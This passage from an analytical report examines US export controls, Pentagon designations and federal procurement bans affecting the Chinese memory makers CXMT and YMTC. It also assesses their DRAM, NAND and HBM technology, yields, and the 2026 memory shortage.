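CXMT was not on the list in August 2026. By mid-November, when Senator Cotton called for tougher action, the Commerce Department had added no companies to the list for more than a year, so CXMT was still not on it. No listing has been publicly reported since.

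### The rules on advanced memory

American suppliers still face limits on what they can sell CXMT. Since October 2022, they have needed a licence to send a Chinese fab any item subject to the export rules for use in making chips, if they know that the fab makes "advanced-node" chips. This applies whether or not the fab's owner is on the Entity List.

The Commerce Department defined advanced NAND as chips with 128 layers or more. YMTC's planned fourth Wuhan fab would make chips with more than 300 layers, far above that threshold. The department originally defined advanced DRAM as chips with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. The half-pitch is half the distance from one line in the chip's repeating pattern to the next.

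In December 2024 the department replaced the DRAM limit with two measurements of the chip itself. A DRAM chip counted as advanced if each memory cell took up less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The cell limit was close to the old limit of an 18-nanometre half-pitch, because a DRAM cell's area is usually six times the square of the half-pitch, or about 0.0019 square micrometres at 18 nanometres.

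The December limits appear to have missed CXMT's newest product. Under those limits, a 16Gb chip had to be smaller than about 56 square millimetres to count as advanced. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, measured CXMT's 16Gb DDR5 chip at about 67 square millimetres, or 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre. In January 2025 the Commerce Department tightened the limits to a cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres or a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, so a 16Gb chip now counts as advanced if it is smaller than 80 square millimetres.

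The January change also classified as advanced any DRAM chip with more than 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon. HBM needs thousands of these connections, so a fab that makes chips for HBM falls under the rule even if its memory cells are fairly large.

The limits apply to individual fabs, not whole companies. An American supplier could need a licence to ship a part to one CXMT building but not to ship the same part to another that makes only older memory. This allows disputes over what each building makes, and the two sides disagree about how well the controls work in practice.

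The December 2024 package also added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, but CXMT was not among them.

Another part of the package restricts sales of finished HBM to China. A company needs a licence if the HBM's bandwidth is more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack's area. A stack of HBM3, the generation CXMT was trying to produce by early 2026, moves about 819 gigabytes per second, or more than seven per square millimetre if it covers 110 square millimetres. The Commerce Department said all the HBM then in production was above the limit. The rule also covers stacks that Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea, because they use American technology.

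The HBM rule restricts sales to China but not purchases from it. Samsung needs a licence to sell HBM3 to a Chinese customer, but an American company could buy HBM3 from CXMT without breaking this rule.

### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish, every year until the end of 2030, a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. YMTC has been on the list since January 2024 and CXMT since January 2025. Both are on the current version, which the Pentagon published on 10 June 2026 in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

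The June notice gives a short reason for each designation, which the Pentagon had previously done only in the version it withdrew in February. The Pentagon listed CXMT because it considers the company affiliated with China's industry ministry and, indirectly, with the commission that oversees state-owned companies. It gives similar reasons for YMTC, but also cites an indirect affiliation with the agency that manages China's defence industry. For SMIC, it cites only indirect ownership by the same commission.

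The Pentagon says that dozens of other companies contribute to military-civil fusion, but it does not say this about CXMT, YMTC or SMIC, or link any of the three to the Chinese armed forces. Moolenaar and Whitesides therefore went beyond the Pentagon's published reasons when they cited CXMT's role in military-civil fusion. The Pentagon may have other evidence, since the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of the list.

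The Pentagon appears to have kept the two memory makers on its list deliberately. *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026), by the international law firm DLA Piper, compares the June list with the one the Pentagon withdrew in February. The only notable difference is that the June list keeps CXMT and YMTC. CXMT had allegedly spent more than a year giving the Pentagon information to support its removal, according to TechSpot's *Chip manufacturer CXMT asks Pentagon to remove it from list* (2026).

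TechSpot also wrongly describes CXMT as "banned in the US". The law firm DLA Piper explains that being on the Section 1260H list does not exclude a company from the market. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) likewise states that a designation does not by itself impose sanctions or prohibit commercial deals.

A Pentagon designation matters mostly because Congress has tied limits on government purchasing to it. The Commerce Department has also treated a company's presence on an earlier Pentagon list as a warning sign, so exporters have to check more carefully whether the customer is a military user. According to Morrison Foerster, the Treasury could also put the company on a separate list that bars Americans from trading its shares.

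### What the government may not buy

Two laws limit federal purchases of the companies' products, and they treat a chip inside a finished computer differently.

| Law | Start date | Buyers covered | Effect on a laptop with CXMT memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 805, direct ban | 30 June 2026 | Pentagon | none, if another company sells the laptop |
| Section 805, indirect ban | 30 June 2027 | Pentagon | probably none, because the chip is a component |
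| Section 5949 | 23 December 2027 | all federal agencies | agencies may not buy it, with some exceptions |

Section 805 of the defence act for 2024 bars the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts with companies on its list, or with companies they control. The section does not stop a defence contractor from dealing with CXMT outside its Pentagon work, although the opening of Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026) suggests otherwise. The direct ban changed little for CXMT, which sells chips to device makers and has no known contracts with the Pentagon.

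From June 2027 the ban will extend to goods and services that incorporate a listed company's products, according to *NDAA Section 805 Inquiries*, a summary by the Pentagon's Office of Industrial Base Policy. The summary leaves out an exception for components, which lawyers describe in JD Supra and in Centre Law Group's *Is A Prohibited Chinese Military Company Part Of Your Supply Chain?* A memory chip soldered inside a laptop is a component, so Section 805 probably does not stop the Pentagon from buying a Dell laptop with CXMT memory.

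Contractors that need more time can ask for a waiver, but they must justify the delay and submit a plan to phase out the listed company's products, according to the text of the law in Wifcon's *Prohibition of the Department of Defense Procurement*. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of the list, told contractors that anyone who waited until 2027 to apply would face "a painful process".

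Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 also restricts components. It names SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, so it applies to them whether or not they are on the Pentagon's list. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include the three companies' chips. For critical systems, the ban also covers products that use other products containing the chips. One example in the government's draft rule is a ground control station that flies a drone containing a banned chip.

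Federal agencies published the draft, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), in the Federal Register in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. The ban would apply even to very small purchases, but agencies could keep equipment they already own and repair it with the banned chips. Until December 2028, they could also buy commercial products that have no alternative source.

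Under the draft, a company selling electronics to the government would have to make reasonable inquiries about where its chips came from and certify that none were covered by the ban. If it later found or suspected that it had supplied a banned chip, it would have to report this within 72 hours, although Congress would have allowed up to 60 days.

This will be hard for PC makers because they often use several companies' memory in the same laptop model, choosing whatever is available when they build each batch. A company that did this with CXMT's chips would have to record which machines contained them and keep those machines away from federal customers. *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* warns that some companies may need to redesign their products. It is simpler to use the chips only in models for other countries, as HP, Asus and Acer do.

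### From a standard chip to a customised one

Suppose an American PC maker wants CXMT memory for a laptop it will sell in Indonesia and Thailand. It orders standard DDR5 chips from CXMT's catalogue, and CXMT ships them to the factory in China that assembles the laptops. The PC maker does not need an export licence, because it has sent CXMT an order and payment but no controlled goods or technology.

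The PC maker does not need an export license to test the chips in its own laboratory either. CXMT follows published industry standards for voltage, timing and the position of the electrical contacts, and the export rules do not restrict published information. The PC maker can design its circuit board around those standards without telling CXMT anything about the board.

Testing becomes legally riskier when chips fail. The PC maker can tell CXMT that some chips fail to meet the published standard at high temperatures. But if it also sends unpublished drawings of its circuit board to help CXMT's engineers find the cause, it may be exporting controlled technology.

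The PC maker then wants a thinner laptop with a longer battery life. It asks CXMT for a chip with a different package and a lower voltage, and CXMT needs unpublished specifications to make it. Sending those specifications is the first step that would clearly require a licence. Stanciuc reports that an American company must have one before it shares product information with either Chinese firm.

For YMTC, this requirement comes from the Entity List. For CXMT, it most likely comes from the rule on advanced fabs, which covers technical information as well as machines. If CXMT makes the new chip in a fab that counts as advanced, the PC maker's specifications would help it develop or produce chips there. If the fab makes only older memory, the PC maker might not need a licence.

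Whether a PC maker needs a US licence to share information depends on where the information comes from and who receives it, not on whether the laptop will be sold in the United States. A Taiwanese company such as Acer or Asus could generally send CXMT its own designs without a US licence, provided the designs did not depend on American technology. Acer and Asus therefore have more freedom than HP to work closely with CXMT.

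The PC maker could also avoid the problem by waiting for CXMT to develop a thinner, low-voltage chip on its own and sell it to everyone. The PC maker could then buy the chip like any other standard part.

Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said memory needs little customisation. If he is right, Apple can buy from CXMT without sharing anything that requires a licence, and the Commerce Department will have no application to refuse. But Apple usually has suppliers adapt memory to its processors, and if it needs CXMT to do the same, the department can block that work by refusing a licence.

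Khan's remark rules out a licence application, but the Commerce Department could still put CXMT on the Entity List without waiting for a request from Apple. Stanciuc therefore goes too far in concluding that the remark rules out any use of export controls.

### CXMT's suit against the Pentagon

CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August 2026 to get off the Section 1260H list, AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reports. It filed the case in the federal district court in Washington and named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the defendants. "CXMT is not affiliated with the Chinese military," the company told the court, according to *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment.

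CXMT calls the designation arbitrary and unsupported by evidence, and it says the Pentagon denied it due process, according to Global Times' *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026). It also argues that it sells ordinary memory for civilian use, made to the same published standards as other makers' memory.

That last argument does not address the Pentagon's published reasons, which concern CXMT's ties to the Chinese state, not what its chips are for. CXMT has a better chance if it can show that those ties are too weak or too ordinary to count. *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) quotes Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, who expects the case to test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-assets regulator are enough to label a company military-linked. He also says recent rulings show that judges are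 willing to examine the government's evidence and grant temporary relief, citing cases involving the sensor maker Hesai, the drone maker DJI and the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec.

Chinese companies can still lose when a court is willing to examine the evidence. In 2025 the same district court upheld the designations of both Hesai and DJI, although in DJI's case the judge rejected some of the Pentagon's reasons. Both companies were still on the list in June 2026, when the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec. The phone maker Xiaomi got itself removed in 2021 by going to court, as Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026) notes. But it was on an older list under a different law, which carried a ban on American investment.

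Alibaba, one of CXMT's shareholders, won a more limited concession. In June 2026 it sued over its own designation, and in July the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* (2026) told contracting officers not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company, or its lobbyists as covered lobbyists, when applying the purchasing bans. The lobbyist exemption relates to a separate law, in force since 30 June, that bars the Pentagon from hiring companies that share lobbyists with a listed Chinese company. That law gives American lobbying firms a strong reason to drop CXMT as a client.

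CXMT says the designation has continuously harmed its business since January 2025, but its sales don't show this. Its revenue rose 874% in the first half of 2026, and it could sell everything it made. The harm to future sales is clearer, because the company wants to enter the American market in the long term.

The court is not known to have ruled by early December 2026. If CXMT wins, it will escape Section 805 and the lobbying restriction, and its customers may worry less about their reputations. But federal agencies will still have to stop buying products with its chips in December 2027, because Congress named CXMT in Section 5949. A win would not change the export controls either, and the Commerce Department could still add CXMT to the Entity List.

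### What an Entity Listing of CXMT would change

Adding CXMT to the Entity List would affect its suppliers most. American companies now need licences mainly to supply CXMT's advanced fabs or to sell it certain types of equipment. If CXMT's entry were as broad as YMTC's, they would need a licence for everything they sent it, including spare parts, software and repair manuals for its oldest production lines. The Commerce Department could refuse the licences or take months to decide.

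The effect on Japanese, Dutch and South Korean suppliers would depend on how the department wrote the entry. An ordinary entry covers foreign-made goods only if they contain enough American parts or fall under one of the rules on American technology. The department can write a broader entry that covers more foreign machines, as it did for Huawei.

Earlier listings of Chinese memory makers had different results. Fujian Jinhua was still starting DRAM production when the Commerce Department listed it in 2018. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers, and US pressure derailed the company's rise, according to *China's Memory-Chip Challenger Faces A Test*. YMTC already had a working fab when the department listed it in 2022, and it has since become one of the world's largest NAND makers. CXMT is much closer to YMTC's position, with several working fabs and plenty of cash, but it has barely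 begun to equip its very large Shanghai site.

The effect on buyers would be smaller at first. HP, Asus and Acer could keep buying standard CXMT chips, just as American companies may buy from YMTC today, and laptops already containing the chips would remain legal. But the companies would have to be more careful about sharing technical information, because even details unrelated to an advanced fab could require a licence.

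Apple's request for an assurance makes sense even though a listing would not prohibit its purchases. Apple buys parts in enormous quantities and needs years of on-time deliveries. If a listing kept CXMT from getting spare parts for its machines, its output might fall after Apple had designed the memory into a phone. Apple would also find it harder to work with CXMT's engineers on technical problems, and would be buying from a company the government had formally called a threat.

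A listing would not give Cotton the market ban he asked for in November. Congress could pass a law to stop private companies from selling devices with CXMT memory in the United States. The Commerce Department also has a separate power to block technology from countries it considers adversaries. It used that power in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans.

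## Whether equipment controls hold the expansion back

The evidence from 2026 suggests that export controls do little to limit how many wafers CXMT and YMTC process, but that they raise the cost of CXMT's memory and help keep Chinese HBM scarce. The controls have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines from both companies for years, yet both are expanding quickly. Some observers conclude that the controls have failed. Others think they still work, because the two companies have to use older or costlier processes and lag behind in HBM. Members of Congress want CXMT on the Entity List because they expect it to grow more slowly without American machines and parts.

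### What each view predicts

People who think the controls have failed point to CXMT's products. Tom's Hardware's *China's banned memory maker CXMT unveils surprising new chipmaking capabilities* treats the company's faster DDR5 and phone memory as proof that it can improve every year despite sanctions. If this view is right, CXMT should introduce new processes roughly on schedule, its costs should fall towards those of the big three, and its HBM yields should catch up with theirs within a few years.

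Shilov, by contrast, describes access to advanced tools as the bottleneck in CXMT's plans for 2030. On this view, CXMT can keep adding wafers, but it will get less memory from each one. Each new process will arrive later than the last or with lower yields, and HBM, the hardest product to make, will lag furthest.

CXMT is expected to add capacity for 235,000 wafers a month from 2026 to 2028. Wang and colleagues forecast the same gain for Micron and smaller gains for SK hynix (210,000) and Samsung (175,000), none of which faces the same restrictions. These figures give little support to the claim that the controls are limiting CXMT's wafer capacity.

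CXMT's shares of the world's DRAM capacity and shipments imply that each of its wafers produced about 70% as much memory as the world average in 2025, and the forecasts for 2027 give almost the same ratio. The gap in ordinary DRAM must be wider, because the big three use many more of their wafers for HBM, which yields far fewer bits per wafer.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

The narrowest half-pitch a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. EUV machines with an aperture of 0.33 use 13.5-nanometre light, which gives a theoretical limit of about 10 nanometres.

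CXMT reports a half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres for its newest process, about a third of the 36-nanometre DUV limit. It achieves this with self-aligned quadruple patterning. A DUV machine first prints lines at four times the final spacing, a half-pitch of about 48 nanometres. The fab coats the lines with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on their sides. It then removes the original lines, leaving two narrow lines in place of each one. Repeating these steps on the new lines gives four lines for each one the machine printed. Doing them only once could reach a half-pitch of 18 nanometres at best.

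Each doubling in quadruple patterning adds several rounds of coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, although the lines themselves do not need four exposures. The fab also needs separate exposures to cut the lines into usable pieces. These steps take machine time, so the fab either processes fewer wafers or needs more machines.

Each extra step can also ruin some chips. Suppose quadruple patterning adds 12 steps to a layer and each one spoils 0.5% of the chips. About 94% of the chips would survive one such layer, and about 79% would survive four. Engineers can reduce these losses with practice, which is one reason yields usually start low and then rise.

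The method suits memory better than processors. chentfred explains in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* that the method restricts how designers can arrange a chip, because the lines naturally form in pairs. A processor needs many irregular patterns, but most of a DRAM chip is the same cell repeated billions of times.

### The G5 platform

CXMT announced on 20 September 2026 that its fifth-generation process, G5, had entered mass production. The company told the state-run Global Times that the capacitors that hold each bit's charge are 45 times as tall as they are wide (Zhang and Tao, 2026, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*). They have to be tall because a smaller cell leaves them less room on the wafer, and the deep, narrow holes they are formed in are difficult to etch evenly. The first G5 products are phone memory chips of 24 gigabits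 each, 50% more than comparable chips of the previous generation.

CXMT also claims at least 50% more chips per wafer than with its previous process. Nordqvist (2026), in *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production*, explains that the comparison uses chips of the same capacity, 8 gigabits, and counts them before testing. The increase therefore does not come on top of the gain from higher-capacity chips. If those chips shrink by the same proportion, a 16Gb chip that took up 67 square millimetres would take up about 45.

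CXMT has not published G5's yield, its cost or how many chips it makes. A low yield could cancel the gain from fitting more chips on each wafer. For example, if a wafer held 1,000 chips under the old process and 90% worked, it produced 900 good chips. A G5 wafer with room for 1,500 produces the same 900 if only 60% work. If a G5 wafer also costs 20% more to process, the yield must exceed 72% for each good chip to cost less than before.

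CXMT's record suggests it can probably reach such yields. Its DDR5 yield was just above 50% in mid-2025, after it had redesigned the chips to fix problems at high and low temperatures, according to *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025* in Tom's Hardware. By August 2026 TrendForce was relaying a figure of 90%, which came from the Chinese site MyDrivers by way of another technology site and may be too high. In June Wang and colleagues suspected the yield was still below the 85% to 90% usual for a mature process of this kind. But CXMT's high profits would be hard to explain if half its chips were still failing.

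G5 has also arrived at least as early as outside specialists expected. In February 2025 DigiTimes cited a TechInsights forecast that G5 samples would appear in the second half of 2026, with doubtful yields because advanced DRAM still needed EUV. CXMT says G5 was in mass production by September. Even if early output is small, this counts against the claim that the controls are delaying each new process.

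How far G5 closes the gap with the big three is less certain. In early 2025 their newest DDR5 chips had features of 12 to 14 nanometres, compared with 16 for CXMT's, and TechInsights put CXMT about three years behind, according to a summary reposted by SemiWiki. If CXMT measures its lines the same way, G5 matches the finest of those chips. But Wang and colleagues class G5 with the older 1a generation, which Micron began shipping in 2021.

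Micron made its 1a chips without EUV, so the lack of EUV cannot by itself explain why CXMT took about five years longer. CXMT was founded in 2016 and had to learn much that its rivals already knew. The EUV ban should matter more for the generations after G5, because each further reduction in line width with DUV machines will require more steps, so it is too early for either side to treat G5 as decisive.

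### The 4F² cell

CXMT also plans to fit more memory on a chip by changing the shape of the cell instead of printing finer lines. Most DRAM cells measure 3F by 2F, or 6F², where F is the half-pitch. A 4F² cell measures 2F by 2F, so 50% more cells fit in the same area at the same line width.

In a 6F² cell, the transistor that controls the flow of charge takes up space beside its connections. The 4F² design stands the transistor upright, with the gate wrapped around it, so the connections and the capacitor can sit above and below it. TechNode's *CXMT plans next-generation DDR5 server memory using denser DRAM architecture* (2026) reports that CXMT is also exploring hybrid bonding, which would let it make the cells and the control circuits separately before joining them. The company has published more than 300 patent families on the design.

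A similar change helped CXMT before. Its early technology drew on patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. Qimonda's design buried part of the transistor in a trench and reduced the memory cell's area from 8F² to 6F².

CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, said in October that server memory modules with 4F² chips would come out by the end of 2026. That is an ambitious date for a new kind of transistor, and CXMT is not known to have launched the modules by early December. If the design works in volume, it would weaken the effect of the EUV ban more than G5 does, because CXMT could gain most of a generation's density without printing finer lines. CXMT would still need good machines for etching and filling very narrow vertical structures.

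### YMTC's bonded wafers

YMTC depends less on fine lithography because NAND makers increase a chip's capacity mainly by stacking more layers. They deposit the layers, etch deep holes through the stack and build memory cells along the walls of each hole. NAND makers do not use EUV, although Tom's Hardware's *YMTC moves ahead with third chipmaking fab in Wuhan despite U.S. sanctions* lists it among the tools YMTC lost when it was put on the Entity List. Losing good etching machines is a more serious problem because each added layer makes the holes deeper.

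YMTC calls its process Xtacking. The company makes the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then flips one wafer and bonds the two so that tiny metal contacts on their surfaces meet. The control circuits sit above or below the cells, so they take up no extra area beside them. Making the circuits separately also protects their transistors from the heat needed to build the cells. But YMTC has to process two wafers and align them very precisely.

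YMTC's first NAND generation had 32 layers and did not use bonding, but all later generations do, according to TechInsights' *Brief View the YMTC Xtacking4.0 Technology*. The fourth generation, Xtacking 3.0, had 232 layers and in late 2022 was competitive with Samsung's and Micron's best NAND. Xtacking 4.0 includes a chip with only 160 layers. TechInsights found that it stores 512 gigabits in about 40 square millimetres and that YMTC's bonding process had matured. A chip with fewer layers needs shallower holes, which may make it easier to produce with the machines YMTC can get.

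Tom's Hardware writes that YMTC could not sustain its 2022 lead without foreign machines. Even if that is right, YMTC still has technology that its rivals want. *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) cites South Korean media reports that Samsung and SK hynix have licensed YMTC's Xtacking bonding technology for NAND with 300 to 400 layers. Beijing is drafting rules that would put this technology under Chinese export controls.

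### Machines, parts and stockpiles

Both companies still need foreign machines. ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines and the most advanced DUV machines. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines for depositing and etching films, and Tokyo Electron of Japan makes machines that coat, etch and clean wafers. Chinese suppliers have made the most progress in etching and deposition, which reduces the effect of the EUV ban because multiple patterning replaces some lithography with those steps.

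Lithography remains the weakest part of the Chinese supply chain. According to Tom's Hardware, the advanced DUV machines from SMEE, a Chinese lithography company, have not produced consistent yields on processors finer than the 28-nanometre generation. Chinese machines reportedly make up 50% of the equipment in YMTC's third fab, and the company aims for up to 70% in its fourth. These shares are a poor measure of its independence, because a fab that imports all its lithography machines cannot make chips without foreign suppliers, even if they provide only 30% of its equipment.

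Chinese chipmakers bought many foreign machines before export controls tightened, and the controls cannot remove them. The machines still need spare parts, chemicals and repairs. Tom's Hardware reports that YMTC has modified older machines and buys some chemicals and maintenance parts through intermediaries, which is slow. A shortage of parts would first cause more frequent breakdowns and lower yields, perhaps years after a new rule took effect. But YMTC's shipments grew by about half in the past year, even though it has been on the Entity List for four years.

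CXMT can buy more freely because it is not on the list, but its American suppliers need licences to equip the fabs that make its newest chips. It is still due to add about 85,000 wafers a month in 2026, using some combination of stockpiled machines, licensed imports, non-American machines and Chinese ones. The mix matters because stockpiled machines, once installed, are not available for later expansion.

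Washington did little to tighten equipment controls in 2026. Members of Congress had asked the Commerce Department to list CXMT, but it did not, and it is not known to have agreed a common policy with American allies. CXMT's growth in 2026 therefore shows what it can do under the existing rules, which still let it buy a good deal of equipment, but is weaker evidence of how it would fare under stricter ones.

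### The state of Chinese HBM

China's lag is easiest to see in HBM. CXMT began mass-producing HBM2, an older generation, about two years ahead of schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. It then struggled with HBM3, and Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported a delay to the second half of 2026. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still having trouble with eight-chip HBM3 stacks and might skip to the next generation, HBM3E.

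On 31 August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* adds that Alibaba's chip company T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon were already testing the chips and could use them in products in 2027.

A later Reuters article, *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026), cited two unnamed people who put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK hynix. One of them expected limited production within two months. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT had sent customers a standard design and one modified to improve yields. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) later combined this account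 with the earlier one and dated the samples for T-Head and Cambricon to October. But both companies were already testing samples in August, so they must have received some by then.

Two bank estimates from December differ on how much the yield has improved. Morgan Stanley wrote on 5 December that CXMT had begun mass production in November with a yield of about 40%. Two days earlier, Nomura had put the yield after final testing at about 25%, according to 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. The banks may be measuring yield at different stages of production. Wang and colleagues assumed in June that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 chips worked when they left the fab and that 70% of the output survived stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%. If Morgan Stanley's 40% refers to chips before stacking, a 70% packaging yield would reduce it to 28%, close to Nomura's figure.

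Yield determines how many wafers CXMT needs for each good stack. Suppose a wafer has room for 560 HBM chips, enough for 70 stacks of eight. It would give 49 good stacks at SK hynix's 70% yield, but only 17 or 18 at 25%. A million good stacks would then take about 57,000 wafers at the lower yield, compared with about 20,000 at SK hynix's.

| Estimate for CXMT | Overall yield | Wafers per good stack, compared with a 70% yield |
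|---|---|---|
| Reuters' sources, October 2026 | 20–30% | 2.3 to 3.5 times as many |
| Nomura, December 2026 | about 25% | 2.8 times |
| Morgan Stanley, December 2026 | about 40% | 1.75 times |
| Target for the second quarter of 2027 | 50–70% | 1 to 1.4 times |

The leading companies give up about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for every gigabyte of HBM they make. At a 25% HBM yield, CXMT would give up roughly eight, assuming its ordinary DRAM yields matched the leaders'. This gives CXMT a stronger commercial reason to make little HBM.

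It is harder to establish how much of the HBM lag comes from equipment controls. Wang and colleagues call stacking the main obstacle, since the chips can crack, warp or bond badly, and note that CXMT and its packaging partners face fewer export restrictions at that stage. But in their model, CXMT loses more yield at the fab than in stacking. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield from 25% to only 35%, while a fab yield of 85% would raise it to about 60%. Poorer machines probably explain part of the loss at the fab, but HBM chips are also larger than ordinary ones and must meet stricter requirements, and CXMT has little practice in making them.

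CXMT's first results may not be unusually bad. 장 repeats a claim that Samsung and SK hynix began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of 10% to 20%. The claim should be treated with caution, because neither company publishes its yields and it comes from the same Chinese site as the 90% figure for CXMT's DDR5. If it is true, CXMT is about two years behind but starting from a better position. However, completion of CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

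### What scarce HBM means for Chinese AI chips

Chinese AI chip designers cannot get enough HBM to raise production, Reuters' sources said. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September as memory became more expensive. Cambricon's third-quarter sales missed expectations as the supply of chips tightened (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*).

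CXMT will relieve only part of China's HBM shortage in 2027. 林 reports that Morgan Stanley expects China to make enough HBM3E that year for about 800,000 AI accelerators, and estimates that more than 80% of the AI chips the country ships will still not have Chinese HBM. Together, the two figures imply that China will ship more than four million AI chips.

The estimate of 800,000 accelerators seems plausible. Wang and colleagues' forecasts imply that CXMT's HBM capacity will average about 42,500 wafers a month in 2027, or 510,000 over the year. At 17.5 good stacks per wafer, that is 8.9 million stacks, enough for 1.1 million accelerators with eight stacks each. Using twelve chips per stack would reduce the number of accelerators to about 740,000, even at the same yield.

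Chinese companies have other sources of HBM, but these are expensive or unreliable. Some companies stockpiled foreign HBM before the December 2024 restrictions. Others buy it through unofficial channels, where Reuters' sources said it can cost several times the normal price. Wang and colleagues describe shipments through offices or partners in third countries. Some of these shipments are partly assembled systems, and the HBM is then removed in China and attached to Chinese processors. These shipments weaken the controls, but the high prices suggest that not much HBM gets through.

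The restriction on selling finished HBM to China creates a shortage there, and the equipment controls make it harder for CXMT to relieve it. The sales restriction also helps CXMT by leaving Chinese customers with few alternatives. Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than foreign products and perform worse, so few companies would choose it in an open market. Chinese AI chip designers will probably buy it anyway, and their orders will pay for the production experience CXMT needs to improve its yields.

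High prices for memory in general could also make it harder for China to expand its use of AI, according to a South Korean securities analyst cited in Wang (2026), *High memory prices could slow China's AI push, analyst says*. The US government has not named high prices as a policy tool, and American cloud companies pay them too.

### Whether shortage profits make up for the controls

The shortage has kept CXMT highly profitable despite its higher costs. Its operating margin in the first quarter of 2026 was about 70%, compared with 73% at SK hynix, 81% at Samsung and 84% at Micron. When a chip sells for several times what it costs to make, a manufacturer can profit even with extra patterning steps, wasted wafers and Chinese machines that do not yet work as well as foreign ones.

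CXMT could not afford this expansion in a normal market. It sold its memory for less than it cost to make in 2023 and 2024, with gross margins of −113% and −4.7% respectively. Its larger scale and better yields would help it in the next slump, but it would lose part of its current profit when prices fell. The boom has enriched every memory maker, so CXMT's high profits don't show that the controls have failed.

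The profits may still permanently weaken the controls. CXMT cannot buy an EUV machine, but it can pay for years of research on designs that need EUV less, such as the 4F² cell. It can also support Chinese equipment makers, whose machines improve fastest when a working fab uses them every day and reports problems. A manufacturer losing money would avoid the risk of using machines that are still being improved. But the big three are earning even more and can spend it on machines CXMT cannot have, so the gap may not close.

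### Evidence to look for in 2027

Independent measurements of G5 would be the most useful evidence on ordinary DRAM. TechInsights can measure a chip's density by taking it apart, but it cannot tell from a finished chip how many others failed. Comparing CXMT's share of the world's bits with its share of wafers would give a better idea of that. If the ratio of bit share to wafer share rises well above 70% as G5 replaces older processes, the equipment limits matter less than their supporters think. If it stays near 70%, the limits are still keeping CXMT's output per wafer nearly a third below the average maker's.

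CXMT reportedly aims to raise its HBM yield to between 50% and 70% by the second quarter. Reaching that target would be strong evidence that the company mainly lacked experience, provided the figure covers finished stacks and the memory runs at HBM3E speeds. If the yield is still around 30% at the end of the year, despite months of production and customers willing to pay very high prices, poor equipment would become a more likely explanation.

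YMTC's third fab will show how well the Chinese machines work, especially if it starts making DRAM in 2027, since DRAM needs finer lithography than NAND. If yields there are good, further American restrictions would have much less effect than those of 2022 did.

The new plants could also fill slowly for reasons unrelated to export controls, such as the time it takes to build them. If CXMT's finished cleanrooms stand empty while DRAM is still scarce and expensive, the likely cause is a lack of machines, but if prices have fallen, CXMT may have decided to wait.

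## How much of the shortage is panic ordering

Panic ordering probably made the memory shortage worse in early 2026, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the shortage has lasted. Phone and PC shipments have since fallen by about a fifth, which should have exposed inflated orders, yet DRAM prices are still rising. Panic ordering's exact share of the shortage is hard to measure because chipmakers cannot easily tell duplicate orders from real ones. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the contract chipmaker SMIC, warned early about panic, but he was too optimistic about when the shortage would ease.

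### What Zhao said

On SMIC's earnings call of 11 February 2026, Zhao said that "everyone is somewhat panicked and anxious" and that this had amplified demand for memory, pushed up prices and increased distributors' stocks. He compared buyers to a traveller who urgently needs one plane ticket and asks three airlines for it, so that one sale looks like three. The English wording is approximate because it comes from a machine-made transcript, *SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*, published by 業績會第一現場.

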